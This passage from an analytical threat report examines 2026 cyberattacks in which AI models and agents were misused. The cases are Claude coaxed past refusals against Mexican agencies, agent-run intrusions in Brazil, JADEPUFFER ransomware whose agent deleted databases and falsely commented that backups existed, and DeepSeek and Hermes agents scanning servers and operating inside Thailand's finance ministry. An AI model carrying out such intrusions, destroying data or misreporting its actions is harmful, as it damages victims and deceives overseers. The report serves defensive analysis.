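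The largest items in the April figures, as SOCRadar lists them, are 195 million taxpayer records from the federal tax authority and about 220 million records from Mexico City's civil registry. The attacker also took 15.5 million vehicle records from the State of Mexico and 2.28 million property records from Michoacán. Jalisco lost fewer records, but they included those of 50,000 patients and 17,000 domestic violence victims.

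These are counts of records, not people. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so 195 million taxpayer records must include companies, dead people or duplicates. If the two largest sets together filled the whole 150 gigabytes, each record would average about 360 bytes, which is enough for a short database entry but not for a scanned document. Oasis Security also puts the stolen data at about 150 gigabytes, and found records of births, marriages and deaths among the files.

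Some figures also describe what the attacker could have taken. Gambit counts 13,800 voter card records that the attacker copied from the national electoral institute, and estimates that the attacker could have accessed tens of millions. Headlines about stolen voter data tend not to distinguish between the two.

The attacker also built a live connection to the tax authority's data and used it to forge tax certificates containing real, current details. Check Point Research calls the crime financially motivated, and the forgeries support that view. In February, Gambit had said it was unclear what, if anything, the attacker had done with the stolen identities. Gambit did not believe a foreign government was involved.

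### What Mexico and the AI companies said

The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026) reported that the tax authority had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The electoral institute said it had identified no breach or unauthorised access in recent months. Jalisco denied that its systems had been breached and said only federal networks were affected. Mexico's national digital agency did not comment. Mexican officials had said in December that they were investigating breaches at several public institutions, but Claims Journal could not establish whether these were part of the same campaign.

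Jalisco's denial contradicts Gambit's claim that the attacker controlled the state's virtual servers and hid malicious programs at 20 state agencies. The tax authority's statement is more limited. A check of access logs can miss an intruder who used valid passwords or removed the traces, and this operator had asked Claude about removing them. Oasis Security also found files on the attacker's server that it linked to a tax administration, and proof of full control of a target system whose owner it did not name. Given the recovered files, it is hard to believe that nothing happened, but it is still unclear how much each body lost. None of these accounts cites a victim who checked the records and confirmed that they were genuine.

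Anthropic confirmed part of the story. It investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. A representative said that the hacker kept testing Claude until its safeguards failed, and that Claude occasionally refused requests even after the hacking began. The company added that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, included probes that can disrupt misuse.

OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts, but said that its tools had refused the attempts at misuse it had identified. That is hard to reconcile with Gambit's findings. In February, Gambit said that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on lateral movement and the chance of detection, and in April it reported the 2,597 analyses by GPT-4.1. OpenAI made its statement before the April report, and may have been describing only the requests that its systems recognised as attacks. A request to summarise a server's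 settings, for example, can look like ordinary maintenance.

### The campaign against Brazilian financial firms

Trend Micro found the second campaign, SHADOW-AETHER-064, in April 2026. The attackers sought financial data, and their scripts contained Portuguese rather than the Spanish found in the Mexican campaign's scripts. Trend Micro recovered no conversations with the model and could not tell which one the attackers used. It inferred that they used an agent because some of the attack scripts contained reasoning and decision-making of the kind that agents write as they work. This is decent evidence that an agent took part, but it does not show what the operator asked for, whether the model refused or how often a person stepped in.

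The attackers broke into outdated web application servers and set up a hidden connection that let the agent work inside the network, much as in Mexico. The agent then looked for other machines, collected passwords from settings files and tried them elsewhere. It also created new accounts and changed the network's central policies to give them administrator rights, and it copied data out of the victims' databases. Trend Micro does not name the victims or say how much they lost.

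Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later described attacks with the same custom connection tool, which it dates to February 2026. The intruders probably got in by emailing a fake CV. Trend Micro had taken the tool's version numbers, which ran up to nine, as a sign of continuous development. Unit 42 saw the attackers try to install all nine versions within two hours, probably because the earlier ones kept failing. Both interpretations may be right, since the last version did have a new function, but the repeated attempts suggest that the attackers did not have much command of the tool.

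Unit 42 also found hundreds of the attackers' scripts in an open directory. It treats the scripts' numbered names, and labels such as "creative" and "careful", as signs that a language model wrote them. This is weak evidence, because people also number their files and retry failed commands. The reasoning that Trend Micro found inside the scripts is stronger evidence.

The quality of the code is a poor guide to the attackers' skill, because both groups had custom tools and a language model probably wrote much of the code in each case. The Brazilian group looks more skilled because it had a narrower aim, used several programs of its own and took over the controls of whole networks, while the Mexican operator went from agency to agency asking Claude what things were. But both made the beginner's mistake of leaving their servers open to researchers.

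### Whether the groups are connected, and what came later

The two campaigns used many of the same tools. Trend Micro at first suspected a link but decided that they were probably separate, mainly because the languages differed. Unit 42 also tracks them separately but found that both hid their traffic behind some of the same relay servers. This could mean that the attackers cooperated, or only that they used the same supplier.

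Unit 42's account suggests that the attacks in Mexico continued after the bans. The team links a group of attacks on a Mexican transport organisation, government ministries and water utilities to the activity that Gambit reported, and its list of the attackers' servers includes the one that Oasis Security had examined. In April 2026 these attackers repeatedly failed to copy the transport organisation's password files before they found a workaround. Their servers were still active in June. One server ran a chat program that can connect to models from several suppliers, which suggests that a person was asking for advice rather than leaving the work to an agent.

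In October 2026 the security firm Straiker reported on another group, CyberCartel, with possible links to Mexico. Tribuna's *Una red vinculada a México usó Claude y Grok en ciberataques* (2026) described attacks on more than 400 Latin American banks. El Punto Crítico's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) described more than 400 financial targets, including payment companies, and listed the Chinese model Kimi alongside Claude and Grok. On 24 September, Straiker had found a database of 4,493 records, including passwords and access keys. The figure of 400 refers to targets, not successful break-ins, and no link has been established between CyberCartel and either of the earlier campaigns.

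## The JADEPUFFER database extortion

Sysdig, a company that sells security software for cloud systems, recorded the agent's programs in the JADEPUFFER case as they ran, with times to the second, but never saw the operator's instructions. Researchers studying the Brazilian campaign had inferred the agent's role from scripts that the attackers left behind. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, presented the case on 1 July as the first documented "agentic ransomware", an extortion operation that a language model drove "end-to-end". Michael Clark is Sysdig's director of threat research, and JADEPUFFER is the company's name for the operator.

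### A decoy and a production server

The attack involved two machines, both reachable by anyone on the internet. The first ran Langflow, a free program for building applications around language models. It had a known vulnerability, CVE-2025-3248, that let outsiders run code on it without logging in. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had added the flaw to its list of actively exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025, more than a year before the attack. The second machine was a database server in everyday use by an organisation. It ran a MySQL database and Nacos, a program from Alibaba that stores the settings other programs need to run and find each other.

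The Langflow machine was almost certainly a decoy, though Clark never calls it one. In his account, the agent saved a stolen file "inside the jail", the system logged that file as a captured artefact, and the agent later reacted to "planted" text. Companies do not normally plant text on their own servers to see whether a language model will respond. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) says that in March the company set up a fleet of decoys with vulnerable copies of Langflow to watch attackers use a different flaw. When JADEPUFFER came back in July, after Sysdig had published its report, the same machine was still open through the same hole, which an ordinary owner would have closed by then.

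The database server was probably real. Clark removed the names of its databases from the published code and calls its owner the victim. But Sysdig observed the damage from the decoy, through the programs the agent ran there against the database server. Sysdig has not named the owner, and Clark cites no confirmation from them.

### From the first entry to the ransom note

On the Langflow machine, the agent first worked out what kind of system it was on and searched it for passwords and keys to AI services, cloud accounts (including accounts with several Chinese providers), cryptocurrency wallets and databases. It copied Langflow's own database, read the copies and deleted them. It then tried default passwords on neighbouring services and got into a file store, where it picked out files whose names suggested they held credentials. It also set the machine to contact the attacker's server every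 half hour. If the machine was a decoy, everything the agent collected there was useless.

The agent then attacked the database server, logging in with the password of the database's most powerful account. It had not found that password on the Langflow machine, and Clark does not know where it came from. The two attacks were therefore less closely linked than "end-to-end" suggests. The agent is not known to have needed anything it found on the Langflow machine to attack the database server, and could presumably have started the second attack from any other computer. Clark calls the second attack lateral movement, but nothing shows that the two machines were on connected networks.

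The password also removed most of the difficulty, because a database administrator can read, change or delete everything in the database. The agent still tried to take over Nacos in three ways. It used an old flaw that bypasses the login, forged a login pass with the signing key that Nacos ships by default, and wrote a new administrator account straight into the database. The forgery failed because the owner had replaced the default key, although Clark contradicts this elsewhere in the same report by listing an unchanged default key among the weaknesses behind the attack. The new account worked at the second attempt. The agent also spent about eight minutes looking for a way from the database into the computer that ran it, but Clark does not report that it found one.

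The agent then encrypted all 1,342 configuration items in Nacos, deleted the originals and their history, and left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address and an email address. Two minutes later it rewrote the note to include the exact count. It also deleted whole databases, choosing them by value and size. In a code comment, the agent wrote that it had already backed up the data to another server, but Clark found no evidence of a copy.

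Paying the ransom would not have restored the data. The agent's program generated a random key, displayed it once and, according to Clark, neither saved it nor sent it anywhere. The key may still have survived in the agent's own logs, because the agent evidently read the output of its other programs and used it to correct its mistakes. But the operator had made no arrangement to keep the key, and it would not have brought back the deleted databases.

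### What the 31-second repair proves

The agent's first attempt to add an administrator account to Nacos went wrong. Sysdig recorded what happened next.

| Time (UTC) | The agent's action |
|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | Adds the account, with a scrambled version of its password |
| 19:34:36 | Tries to log in and fails |
| 19:34:48 | Tries the default login, and scrambles a simpler password |
| 19:35:07 | Deletes the account and creates it again, scrambling the password by a different method |
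| 19:35:18 | Logs in |

The corrected attempt came 31 seconds after the failed login, and the successful login came 11 seconds after that. The corrected program was 15 lines long. Clark argues that a person would need much longer to read the failure, work out the cause and write those lines.

Nobody types that fast, but a person could have prepared the second program in advance, and an ordinary script could have included a second method in case the first failed. The pauses of 12 and 19 seconds are evidence against a script, which would normally try its fallback within a fraction of a second. They are about as long as a language model might need to read a result and write a short program.

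The timing does not prove that the agent understood the fault. Clark suspects that the first method stored a blank instead of the scrambled password, and credits the agent with an accurate diagnosis. But the agent changed the password and the method at the same time, so the successful login does not show which change made it work.

The variety of the agent's repairs is stronger evidence against a prewritten script than the speed of this one. When the file store returned a response in an unexpected format, the agent's next program could read that format. When the server rejected the forged pass, the agent stopped trying to forge one. When links between databases prevented it from deleting one of them, it switched off the check that protected those links, deleted the database and switched the check back on. A script's author might have foreseen one of these problems, but probably not all of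 them.

A person may still have been watching throughout. The repair is also a poor measure of how fast the whole attack went. Clark reports more than 600 separate programs in "a compressed window" without saying how long that was, and the search for a way out of the database alone took eight minutes. In ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, Roey Eliyahu, the head of Salt Security, nevertheless concluded from the repair that defenders now have seconds rather than hours between the first warning and serious damage.

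### Comments, planted text and a strange ransom address

The repair is one of four lines of evidence Clark offers that an AI agent carried out the attack. Another is that the programs were full of comments explaining each step, including which databases were "High-ROI", meaning likely to bring the best return. Language models routinely write such comments, but people rarely do for a command they will use only once. The comments are therefore good evidence that a model wrote the code. They would also appear if a person had asked a chatbot for each program and pasted it in, but a person is unlikely to have done that 600 times in a short period.

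Clark also reports that, in sessions weeks apart, the model read text planted on the target and took an action that made sense only if it had understood the text. This would be the most direct evidence of an agent, because it would show a model reading results and acting on them. But Clark has not disclosed the text or the action, so nobody else can judge the test.

Clark (2026), in *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*, describes an earlier case that gives some idea of how such a test works. In an attack on 29 May, an error message contained a planted marker that referred to another address on the server, and the attacker's software requested that address. Clark argues that a person would have skipped over the marker. That may be true, but some ordinary programs visit every address they find, and they would have passed this test too. It would be much stronger evidence of an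 AI agent if the software had followed a written instruction that required understanding English.

The last line of evidence is the Bitcoin address in JADEPUFFER's ransom note. It is the standard example of its type in Bitcoin's documentation, so it would have appeared many times in a language model's training data, and the model might have filled it in when it had no real address. But the address belongs to a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin and has 737 transactions, and somebody moves every deposit out immediately. Clark could not tell whether the model had made up the address or the operator had supplied it, because Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions.

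It seems more likely that the model invented the address. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the operator controlled the same address that the documentation uses as its example. Even so, the address adds little to the case for an agent, because a careless person could have copied it from the documentation. Clark calls the question "unresolved" in a heading.

The comments and the varied repairs are strong evidence that an agent was running these programs, but they cannot show what it had been told to do.

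### What the person did

Clark said in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a person had set up the operation, provided the server that controlled it and the one meant for stolen data, and chosen the victim. A stronger version of the story spread quickly. OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, describes the agent as destroying the data "without human intervention".

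The origin of the database password is the largest gap in the story. CyberScoop infers that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in, and according to ITPro, Clark clarified that a person found the credentials. Both accounts are plausible, but Sysdig's technical report leaves the origin unknown. The operator could also have bought the password, or had an agent find it in an earlier session that Sysdig did not see.

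CyberScoop also reported evidence that the attacker used several models, but the only support it gives is that the agent tried to steal keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini from the victim's systems. This does not show which model the agent ran on, and Clark's report does not identify it.

Three weeks after the first report, Clark's colleague Morin (2026) wrote in *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, "A human pointed AI at a target, and AI did the rest autonomously." On the autonomy scale, that would mean the AI completed several stages in a row without new orders. This is a reasonable reading of the recording if the operator sent no orders along the way and the password counts as part of pointing the AI at the target. By late August, "the first documented case" had become "one of the first" in the notes to *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an episode of the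 Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast with Clark and Morin as guests.

*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who complained that many reports used the name JADEPUFFER for the agent and lost sight of the person directing it. Walton thought that person looked like an amateur because they had let the agent encrypt a system without making sure they had the key, and had not given it a Bitcoin address for the ransom.

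Clark draws a different lesson, that the skill needed to run ransomware has fallen to "whatever it costs to run an agent". Both lessons could be right, since an amateur with an agent can evidently destroy a database. But extortion also requires a way to collect the money and, if victims are to keep paying, a way to return the data. This operator apparently had no way to return the data and perhaps no way to collect the money. The most important step was getting an administrator's password for someone else's production server, and that is the one step there is no evidence the agent performed.

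### ENCFORGE and the missing file

JADEPUFFER returned to the Langflow machine in July. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) attributes the new attack to the same operator mainly because the ransom note gave the same email address as before. Sysdig had already published that address, so an imitator could have copied it, but the attack also came from the same IP address as the first one, which is harder to imitate. If this was the same operator, the email address was probably real, although Clark's first report had raised the possibility that the model invented it.

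This time the agent tried to install ENCFORGE, a finished ransomware program that searches a whole computer for about 180 types of file, including trained AI models, the data used to train them, and the indexes that AI applications use to search documents. ENCFORGE also corrects the mistake with the key by locking the encryption key with a public key built into the program, so whoever holds the matching private key can restore the files.

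Clark estimates that rebuilding a single specialised model would cost a company $75,000 to $500,000, and warns that encrypted models often cannot be restored from backups. This warning is too strong, since model files can be copied like any others, and Clark recommends keeping copies. However, a backup may be weeks out of date, and a company that loses both the model and its training data would have much more to rebuild.

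The attack is not known to have encrypted any files. The agent tried to download ENCFORGE from the attacker's server, but the file did not arrive. In about five and a half minutes, it then wrote seven versions of a program to break out of its container and run ENCFORGE on the host computer. Clark presents this as the same behavior as the 31-second repair, applied to a harder problem.

It looks more like a misdiagnosis. The agent quickly built an inventive program to copy ENCFORGE out of the container, even though a check had already shown that the file was not there. Sysdig later found ENCFORGE on the attacker's server under a slightly different name from the one the agent had requested, and the requested name produced an error. Unless the operator had renamed the file in the meantime, the agent only needed to correct the name.

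Clark also takes ENCFORGE as proof that the operator improved greatly within days. That assumes the operator had it written between the two attacks, but the operator could have bought it or had it finished earlier. There is also no good evidence that a model wrote it. Clark says the program's detailed help text is typical of AI-driven attackers, but programs of this kind usually have help text regardless of who writes them.

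### The notebook servers in May

The marker in the error message came from the second of two attacks in May 2026 on servers running marimo, a tool for writing and running code in a web browser. In that attack, on 29 May, the agent first sent harmless text to check that its method of delivering programs worked. It then broke out of its container, read the host computer's password file and login keys, and used a token it had found to copy the secrets stored in the system that managed the containers. Clark says the agent chose each step based on the result of the previous one.

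The first attack, on 10 May, was also the first in which Sysdig believes it recorded an agent. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) attributes only the later part of the attack to the agent. The attacker entered the marimo server through a known vulnerability and took the keys to a cloud account. The attacker used these keys to fetch a login key for another server, and from there copied an internal database. The work on that server took 113 seconds, in eight sessions from six internet addresses.

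Clark gives four reasons for thinking that a model composed the commands as it went:

- **The format of the commands.** They put markers between results and cut long results short, which suits a model that can read only so much text at once. This is the best of the four.
- **A planning remark.** A line in Chinese among the commands meant "See what else we can do." A model thinking aloud could easily have produced it, but so could a person, and it does not establish the operator's nationality.
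- **Reused results.** The attacker read a password from a file and used it in the next step. Clark concedes that a well-written script could do this too.
- **A guess about the database.** The attacker copied a table called "credential", which Clark says nothing on the server had indicated would exist. But the attacker had asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds earlier.

Sysdig's timing of the attack is also wrong. Clark's timeline runs from 18:23:44 to 19:32:23, about 69 minutes, but he puts the whole operation at under an hour. Sysdig recorded no activity for 48 of those minutes, between the end of the session on the marimo server and the first use of the stolen cloud keys. Clark thinks the attacker was moving the keys from one set of tools to another.

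According to Morin, a person who directs a model step by step leaves breaks in the timeline, while an agent "doesn't pause". Morin says the attack of 10 May showed no hesitation, but by that test the 48-minute gap suggests that a person stepped in halfway. The part that Sysdig can most convincingly attribute to an agent lasted less than two minutes.

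## The lone operator who ran DeepSeek against exposed servers in May 2026

Unit 42 found an agent's log of another operation from May 2026, including the agent's reasoning, on a server that the agent had accidentally opened to the internet. It published its analysis on 30 July 2026. Sysdig had no such log for the marimo attacks that May, and had to infer the agent's part in them from the commands that reached its machines.

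The operator used the names knaithe and KnYuan. Unit 42 places this person in Zhuhai, in southern China, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that Unit 42's researchers believed the attacker was independent of any state. The operator already maintained a program, 1DayNews, that collected reports of serious new flaws from 17 sources, used DeepSeek to pick out the ones an attacker could use, and sent alerts through Telegram.

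For the attacks, the operator ran DeepSeek inside Hermes and gave it orders over Telegram. The agent had a saved procedure for searching FOFA, a search engine that lists servers and devices reachable from the internet. Hermes has limited approval checks, although Unit 42 writes that it has "no built-in safety layer".

### One instruction and two products

The session that Unit 42 describes took place on 7 May. Unit 42 recovered the operator's first instruction but no later ones. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from the university security centre UT Austin RSOC, goes further and says the operator sent one instruction and walked away. The log cannot show whether the operator was still watching. Unit 42's description also does not quote the instruction, so it is hard to tell how much of what followed the operator had asked for.

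The agent began with Langflow, which JADEPUFFER also attacked, but used a newer flaw that lets outsiders run code on the server. Sysdig had seen attackers use this flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure on 17 March, before anyone had published an exploit. Seven weeks later, the agent downloaded a public exploit, used FOFA to find 84 Langflow servers, and scanned them.

According to Unit 42, one of the 84 live deployments was vulnerable, although the agent's notes mention three. The exploit needed either a server that logged visitors in automatically or the identifier of an application that the owner had made public, and the agent had neither. The agent wrote, "Deployments small (84 alive), exploitable probably 0," and decided to look for a flaw in something more widely used.

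The agent counted the servers running each of ten kinds of product, then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for exploits published in 2026 and sorted them by stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. It settled on n8n, a program that links other programs to automate routine work. The n8n exploit had 258 stars and targeted a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. The agent took the stars as a sign that attackers were using the flaw widely, which was a poor inference because defenders and curious programmers also give stars to exploits.

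The exploit, which was already public, combined two flaws. One lets an outsider read files on the server, which can be enough to forge an administrator's login, and the other lets a logged-in user run commands. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) dates the fix for the first flaw to November 2025 and the public exploit to 7 January 2026. The same month, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's alert *Vulnerabilities affecting n8n* warned that a public exploit combined the two. The agent contributed by finding the code, reading which versions it worked on and looking for servers that ran them.

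The agent looked only at servers in China. Andy Piazza, who directs threat research at Unit 42, told Cybersecurity Dive that the team did not know whether this targeting was intentional. The agent checked which version each server was running and classed three as vulnerable. One had three web forms, all of which required a login. The agent then went back to the exploit code and found that the exploit needed a form open to anyone. The recovered log ends after the agent scanned more than 50 other Chinese servers in parallel and found no open forms.

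The agent had therefore chosen its target before checking what the exploit required. Even the count of three may be too high, because one of those servers ran version 1.18.0 and Rapid7 lists the first flaw as affecting only version 1.65.0 and later.

This session comes close to the top level of the autonomy scale. The agent picked the product and the servers, whereas people chose the target organisations in the espionage campaign run through Claude Code. But the agent got no further than looking for a way in, so the log doesn't show how it would have handled privilege escalation or lateral movement.

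### What 40 failed probes can prove

The numbers shrank quickly at each step.

| Step | Langflow | n8n in China |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that FOFA listed | 84 | 25,209 |
| Servers the agent sampled | All | About 100 |
| Servers the agent probed | All | About 40 |
| Vulnerable, by Unit 42's count | 1 | 3 |
| Servers the agent broke into | 0 | 0 |

For n8n, the sample behind the last row is too small to show that the method does not work. If the agent picked its servers at random and a share *p* of all the listed servers was open to the attack, the chance that all 40 probes would fail is (1 − *p*)^40. That chance is still 5 percent when *p* is about 7.2 percent. The rule of three, a common shortcut that divides 3 by the number of tries, gives 7.5 percent.

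So with 95 percent confidence, up to 7.5 percent of the 25,209 listed servers, or about 1,900, could have been open. If 1 percent had been open, an attacker could have taken about 250 servers, but an agent that tried 40 of the listed servers would have found no open ones about two times in three.

The figure of 1,900 is a ceiling, and the result fits zero just as well. It also depends on several things that Unit 42 does not settle:

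- **How the agent chose its sample.** If it took the first results that FOFA returned, they may not resemble the rest.
- **How many servers answered.** Unit 42 writes that most were unreachable or did not respond. If only 20 of the 40 answered, the ceiling for working servers rises to 15 percent.
- **Whether the later scan counts.** Adding the 50 or so servers that the agent checked for open forms would lower the ceiling to just over 3 percent, or about 840 servers.
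- **What FOFA counts.** It listed 647,017 n8n servers worldwide. In January, Cybersecurity Dive had reported a count of just over 230,000 from Shadowserver and about 26,000 from Censys, which both scan the internet. Some of the difference may be growth, but FOFA's list probably also contains duplicates and dead entries. In that case, 1,900 entries would be far fewer than 1,900 servers.

Even with these problems, the agent's failure is not evidence that a larger run would fail. Ordinary scanning software, which the agent could have run, could have checked the whole Chinese list for open forms. Unit 42 thinks the agent sampled to save computing costs and describes this as a strength, but sampling was a poor choice for an attacker looking for a rare mistake among thousands of servers.

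Unit 42 also writes that the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes", but it does not give the session's length or explain how it estimated the hours. Few people would check 40 version numbers by hand, and this operator's manual attacks also used FOFA and purpose-built scanners. The agent saved the operator perhaps an afternoon of reading about ten kinds of product and choosing one.

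### Was the margin of failure narrow?

Unit 42 concludes that "the margin of failure was narrow". It argues that only the targets' settings stopped the agent, and that servers with weaker default settings would have been compromised.

BeyondMachines' *Critical Langflow RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within Hours* reports that Langflow logs visitors in automatically by default, which makes the attack much easier. The server the agent found had automatic login switched off. The exploit would probably have worked if the owner had kept the default.

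The argument is wrong about n8n's default settings. King (2026), in *The Ni8mare Test*, examined the flaw for the security-testing company Horizon3.ai the day after its disclosure. The attack needs a form that the owner has built and opened to the public. It also needs a way to get the stolen file off the server, which a default n8n installation does not provide. King found no customer with an exploitable configuration, even among those running vulnerable versions, though he does not say how many servers he checked. The agent had picked a flaw that had the maximum severity score but was very hard to exploit, as King had reported in January.

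King's figures also suggest a more realistic number than 1,900. He found about 70,000 n8n servers through another search engine, and only 76 of them had a chatbot component, which is one possible way of getting a file out. The same proportion of FOFA's Chinese list would be about 27 servers. Even if all of them had been open to the attack, the agent would have needed about 640 random probes for an even chance of hitting one. There are other ways to get a file out, so 27 is a rough guide and not an upper limit. By this estimate, the agent's 40 probes had little chance of success, but a scan of the entire list might have found something.

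"Narrow" could mean that each attack lacked only one condition, or that a few more tries would have succeeded. Unit 42 has decent evidence for the first, at least with Langflow, and almost none for the second. Paganini (2026) stretches the claim further in *AI Runs the Hack*, writing that the targets' configuration "happened to be tighter than average". Unit 42 made no such comparison, and King's results suggest that the n8n targets were ordinary.

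Unit 42's argument that the direction matters more than this one result is better supported. In October, Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reported that a hacker's agents had allegedly breached more than 100 companies' websites for about $5,000. In November, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) described break-ins with a different agent framework. Those attackers succeeded where this operator did not, but they used other tools against other targets, so their success does not show that this operator's agent came close to breaking in.

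### What the operator did by hand

While the agent was getting nowhere, the operator was also attacking servers directly. All the confirmed successes came from this manual work.

| Product | Who attacked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Agent | No access |
| n8n | Agent | No access |
| Citrix NetScaler, which gives staff remote access | Operator | Data from three organisations |
| marimo | Operator | Commands run on 11 servers |
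| Apache Tomcat, a web server program | Operator | Attempts on nine servers |
| VPN software in Windows | Operator | Attempts on three systems |

The operator had also downloaded code for a flaw in the firewall software of Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company. The code did not work, and Unit 42 found no sign that the operator had run it.

The data from the three organisations were fragments of their NetScaler devices' memory. The operator searched the fragments for the cookies that keep users logged in. These could have let the operator take over users' sessions, but Unit 42 does not report that this happened. The operator returned to one target, a government body in Malaysia, over several days, adjusted the attack to extract as much memory as possible, and later hid behind a proxy. The agent did not pursue any single target as persistently in the recovered session.

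"Overall, they weren't very successful," Piazza said in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*. He said the operator had reached the perimeter of a couple of organisations and got "some basic data", and that most of the AI attacks his team sees do not succeed. His employer sells protection against such attacks and could benefit from exaggerating the threat, which makes his assessment somewhat more credible.

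The contrast between the agent and the operator is not a fair test of one against the other, because they attacked different products through different flaws, and the operator may have chosen flaws that were easier to use. The operator's success rate is also unknown. Unit 42 found evidence that the operator had attacked a batch of servers listed in a file, but the operator had deleted the file, so the failures can't be counted.

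Even where the work was "manual", a model could have helped to write the programs that the operator ran. The operator had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to the folders used for developing exploits. Unit 42 calls the overlap between those folders and the successful attacks "notable", but it recovered no Codex conversations and could not confirm that Codex had done any work there.

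### More than 460 targets

Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets that the operator tried to exploit. It says some of the attempts were autonomous and others manual, but it does not give the number of each.

The published details cover fewer than half of the targets. The 84 Langflow servers, the 100 or so n8n servers in the sample and the 26 systems in the manual attacks come to about 210, which leaves some 250 that Unit 42 does not assign to either the agent or the operator. Even 210 overstates the number of attempted break-ins, because the agent went no further than scanning for most of its targets and never reached many of them.

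Other accounts attributed the whole total to the agent. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026), from a security advisory firm, described a campaign against 460 targets, run "largely without human intervention". It said the agent obtained login cookies from three systems, but the agent did not attack those systems. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, likewise attributed the data theft to the AI-driven attacks.

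Readers who stopped at the summary of Unit 42's report would reasonably have concluded that an AI agent had broken into three organisations, and Unit 42 is partly to blame. It wrote in the summary that the agent's research led it to seven sets of flaws, but a table further down marks five of the seven as manual. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* followed the summary and introduced the complete list as the flaws the agent had turned to, although several entries are labelled "manual".

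### How the agent exposed its owner's files

Outsiders know all this because the agent made a mistake. In response to a command over Telegram, it started a small file server, a program that makes a folder available to other computers. It ran the server from the operator's home directory instead of a separate folder. Anyone who found the address could then read the operator's attack scripts, target lists, access keys for AI services and command history, as well as the agent's session logs.

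The operator had been more careful. Unit 42 found that they had emptied the exploit folders after use and limited what Codex stored. The agent's log therefore survives in detail, while part of the evidence of the operator's manual work is gone.

Unit 42 is partly right to argue that agents create a new risk for attackers who use them. An agent leaves a written record of its reasoning, which an investigator would not get from a person working alone. But people left servers open long before there were agents, and the attackers in Mexico and Brazil made the same mistake.

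The Telegram command is evidence that the operator gave the agent quite ordinary orders at some point, so the single instruction of 7 May does not describe how the operator used the agent throughout the campaign.

### OpenAI's refusals and the disabled account

The operator had set up access to Claude Code and Codex through a third-party service, which Unit 42 believes was meant to make the activity harder to trace. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies. Before Unit 42 shared its findings, further attempts had led OpenAI's safety systems to flag and disable an account that the company believes was connected to the campaign.

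Unit 42's report is the only source for OpenAI's statement, and it does not give the number of refusals, their dates or the requests themselves. It is also unclear whether the disabled account belonged to the operator or to the intermediary service. As in the Mexican case, the statement may cover only the requests that OpenAI's systems recognised as violations.

Unit 42 suggests that safeguards at the American companies probably pushed the operator toward DeepSeek. The refusals support this for OpenAI, but the recovered files do not support it for Anthropic. The Claude Code history holds ten entries, all of them connection tests, model checks or software installation, and the operator does not appear to have asked Claude to attack anything. The OECD entry nevertheless describes "Western AI platforms" as refusing offensive tasks.

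## The intrusion into Thailand's Ministry of Finance in mid-2026

The operator in Zhuhai ran DeepSeek in Hermes against servers that the agent never got into. Two months later, an agent run in Hermes was operating on machines inside Thailand's Ministry of Finance. In July 2026, while the intrusion was still going on, Hunt.io and Bob Diachenko found the attacker's exposed workspace, a server in Hong Kong, and they published *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* on 23 July.

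According to their report, the attack was "largely driven by Hermes". The recovered files are good evidence that somebody broke into the ministry and that an agent ran commands there, but much weaker evidence of how much of the attack the agent carried out.

### Three folders on a server in Hong Kong

Hunt.io copied three publicly accessible folders from the server, containing 585 files (470 megabytes) in total. The first, copied on 9 July, held 145 files, including exploits, scripts for testing mailboxes and the agent's logs. The second, copied on 10 July, held 62 compiled malware programs ready for delivery, which took up 376 megabytes, or four-fifths of the total. The third, copied on 13 July, held 378 files, including more exploits and details of the ministry's internal network.

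Hunt.io dates the start of the operation to mid or late June. The earliest trace it publishes is a security certificate from 26 June on a second server, which it linked to the first because their certificates followed the same pattern. The certificate shows when the attacker was preparing servers, but the break-in could have come earlier or later. The Hong Kong server also presented a certificate in 2025, but Hunt.io considers it unrelated to this operation.

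Some press coverage confused these dates. In *Нейросеть с доступом ко всему*, a story on the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) wrote in the headline that Thailand had been hacked in three days without human involvement. Hunt.io copied the folders on three different days, but those dates don't show how long the break-in took.

### Tools built for one ministry

The operator's scripts contain the names of the ministry's machines and internal addresses that can't be reached directly from the internet, so whoever wrote them already knew a good deal about the network. The scripts targeted an IT committee's administration panel, the mail system, a document archive, an application server and a Hadoop cluster (a group of machines that together store and process large amounts of data).

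Most of the custom code was for the Hadoop cluster. The main script was meant to log in, load a small program and use database queries to run commands on the underlying machines. It relied on a default setting that accepts any name and password. The scripts for the application server also tried the default login. Neither approach would work against an organisation that had changed the defaults, as Hunt.io recommends. Hunt.io adds that a web server contacting a Hadoop machine is a strong warning sign in itself, which would be true whether a person or an agent had sent the commands.

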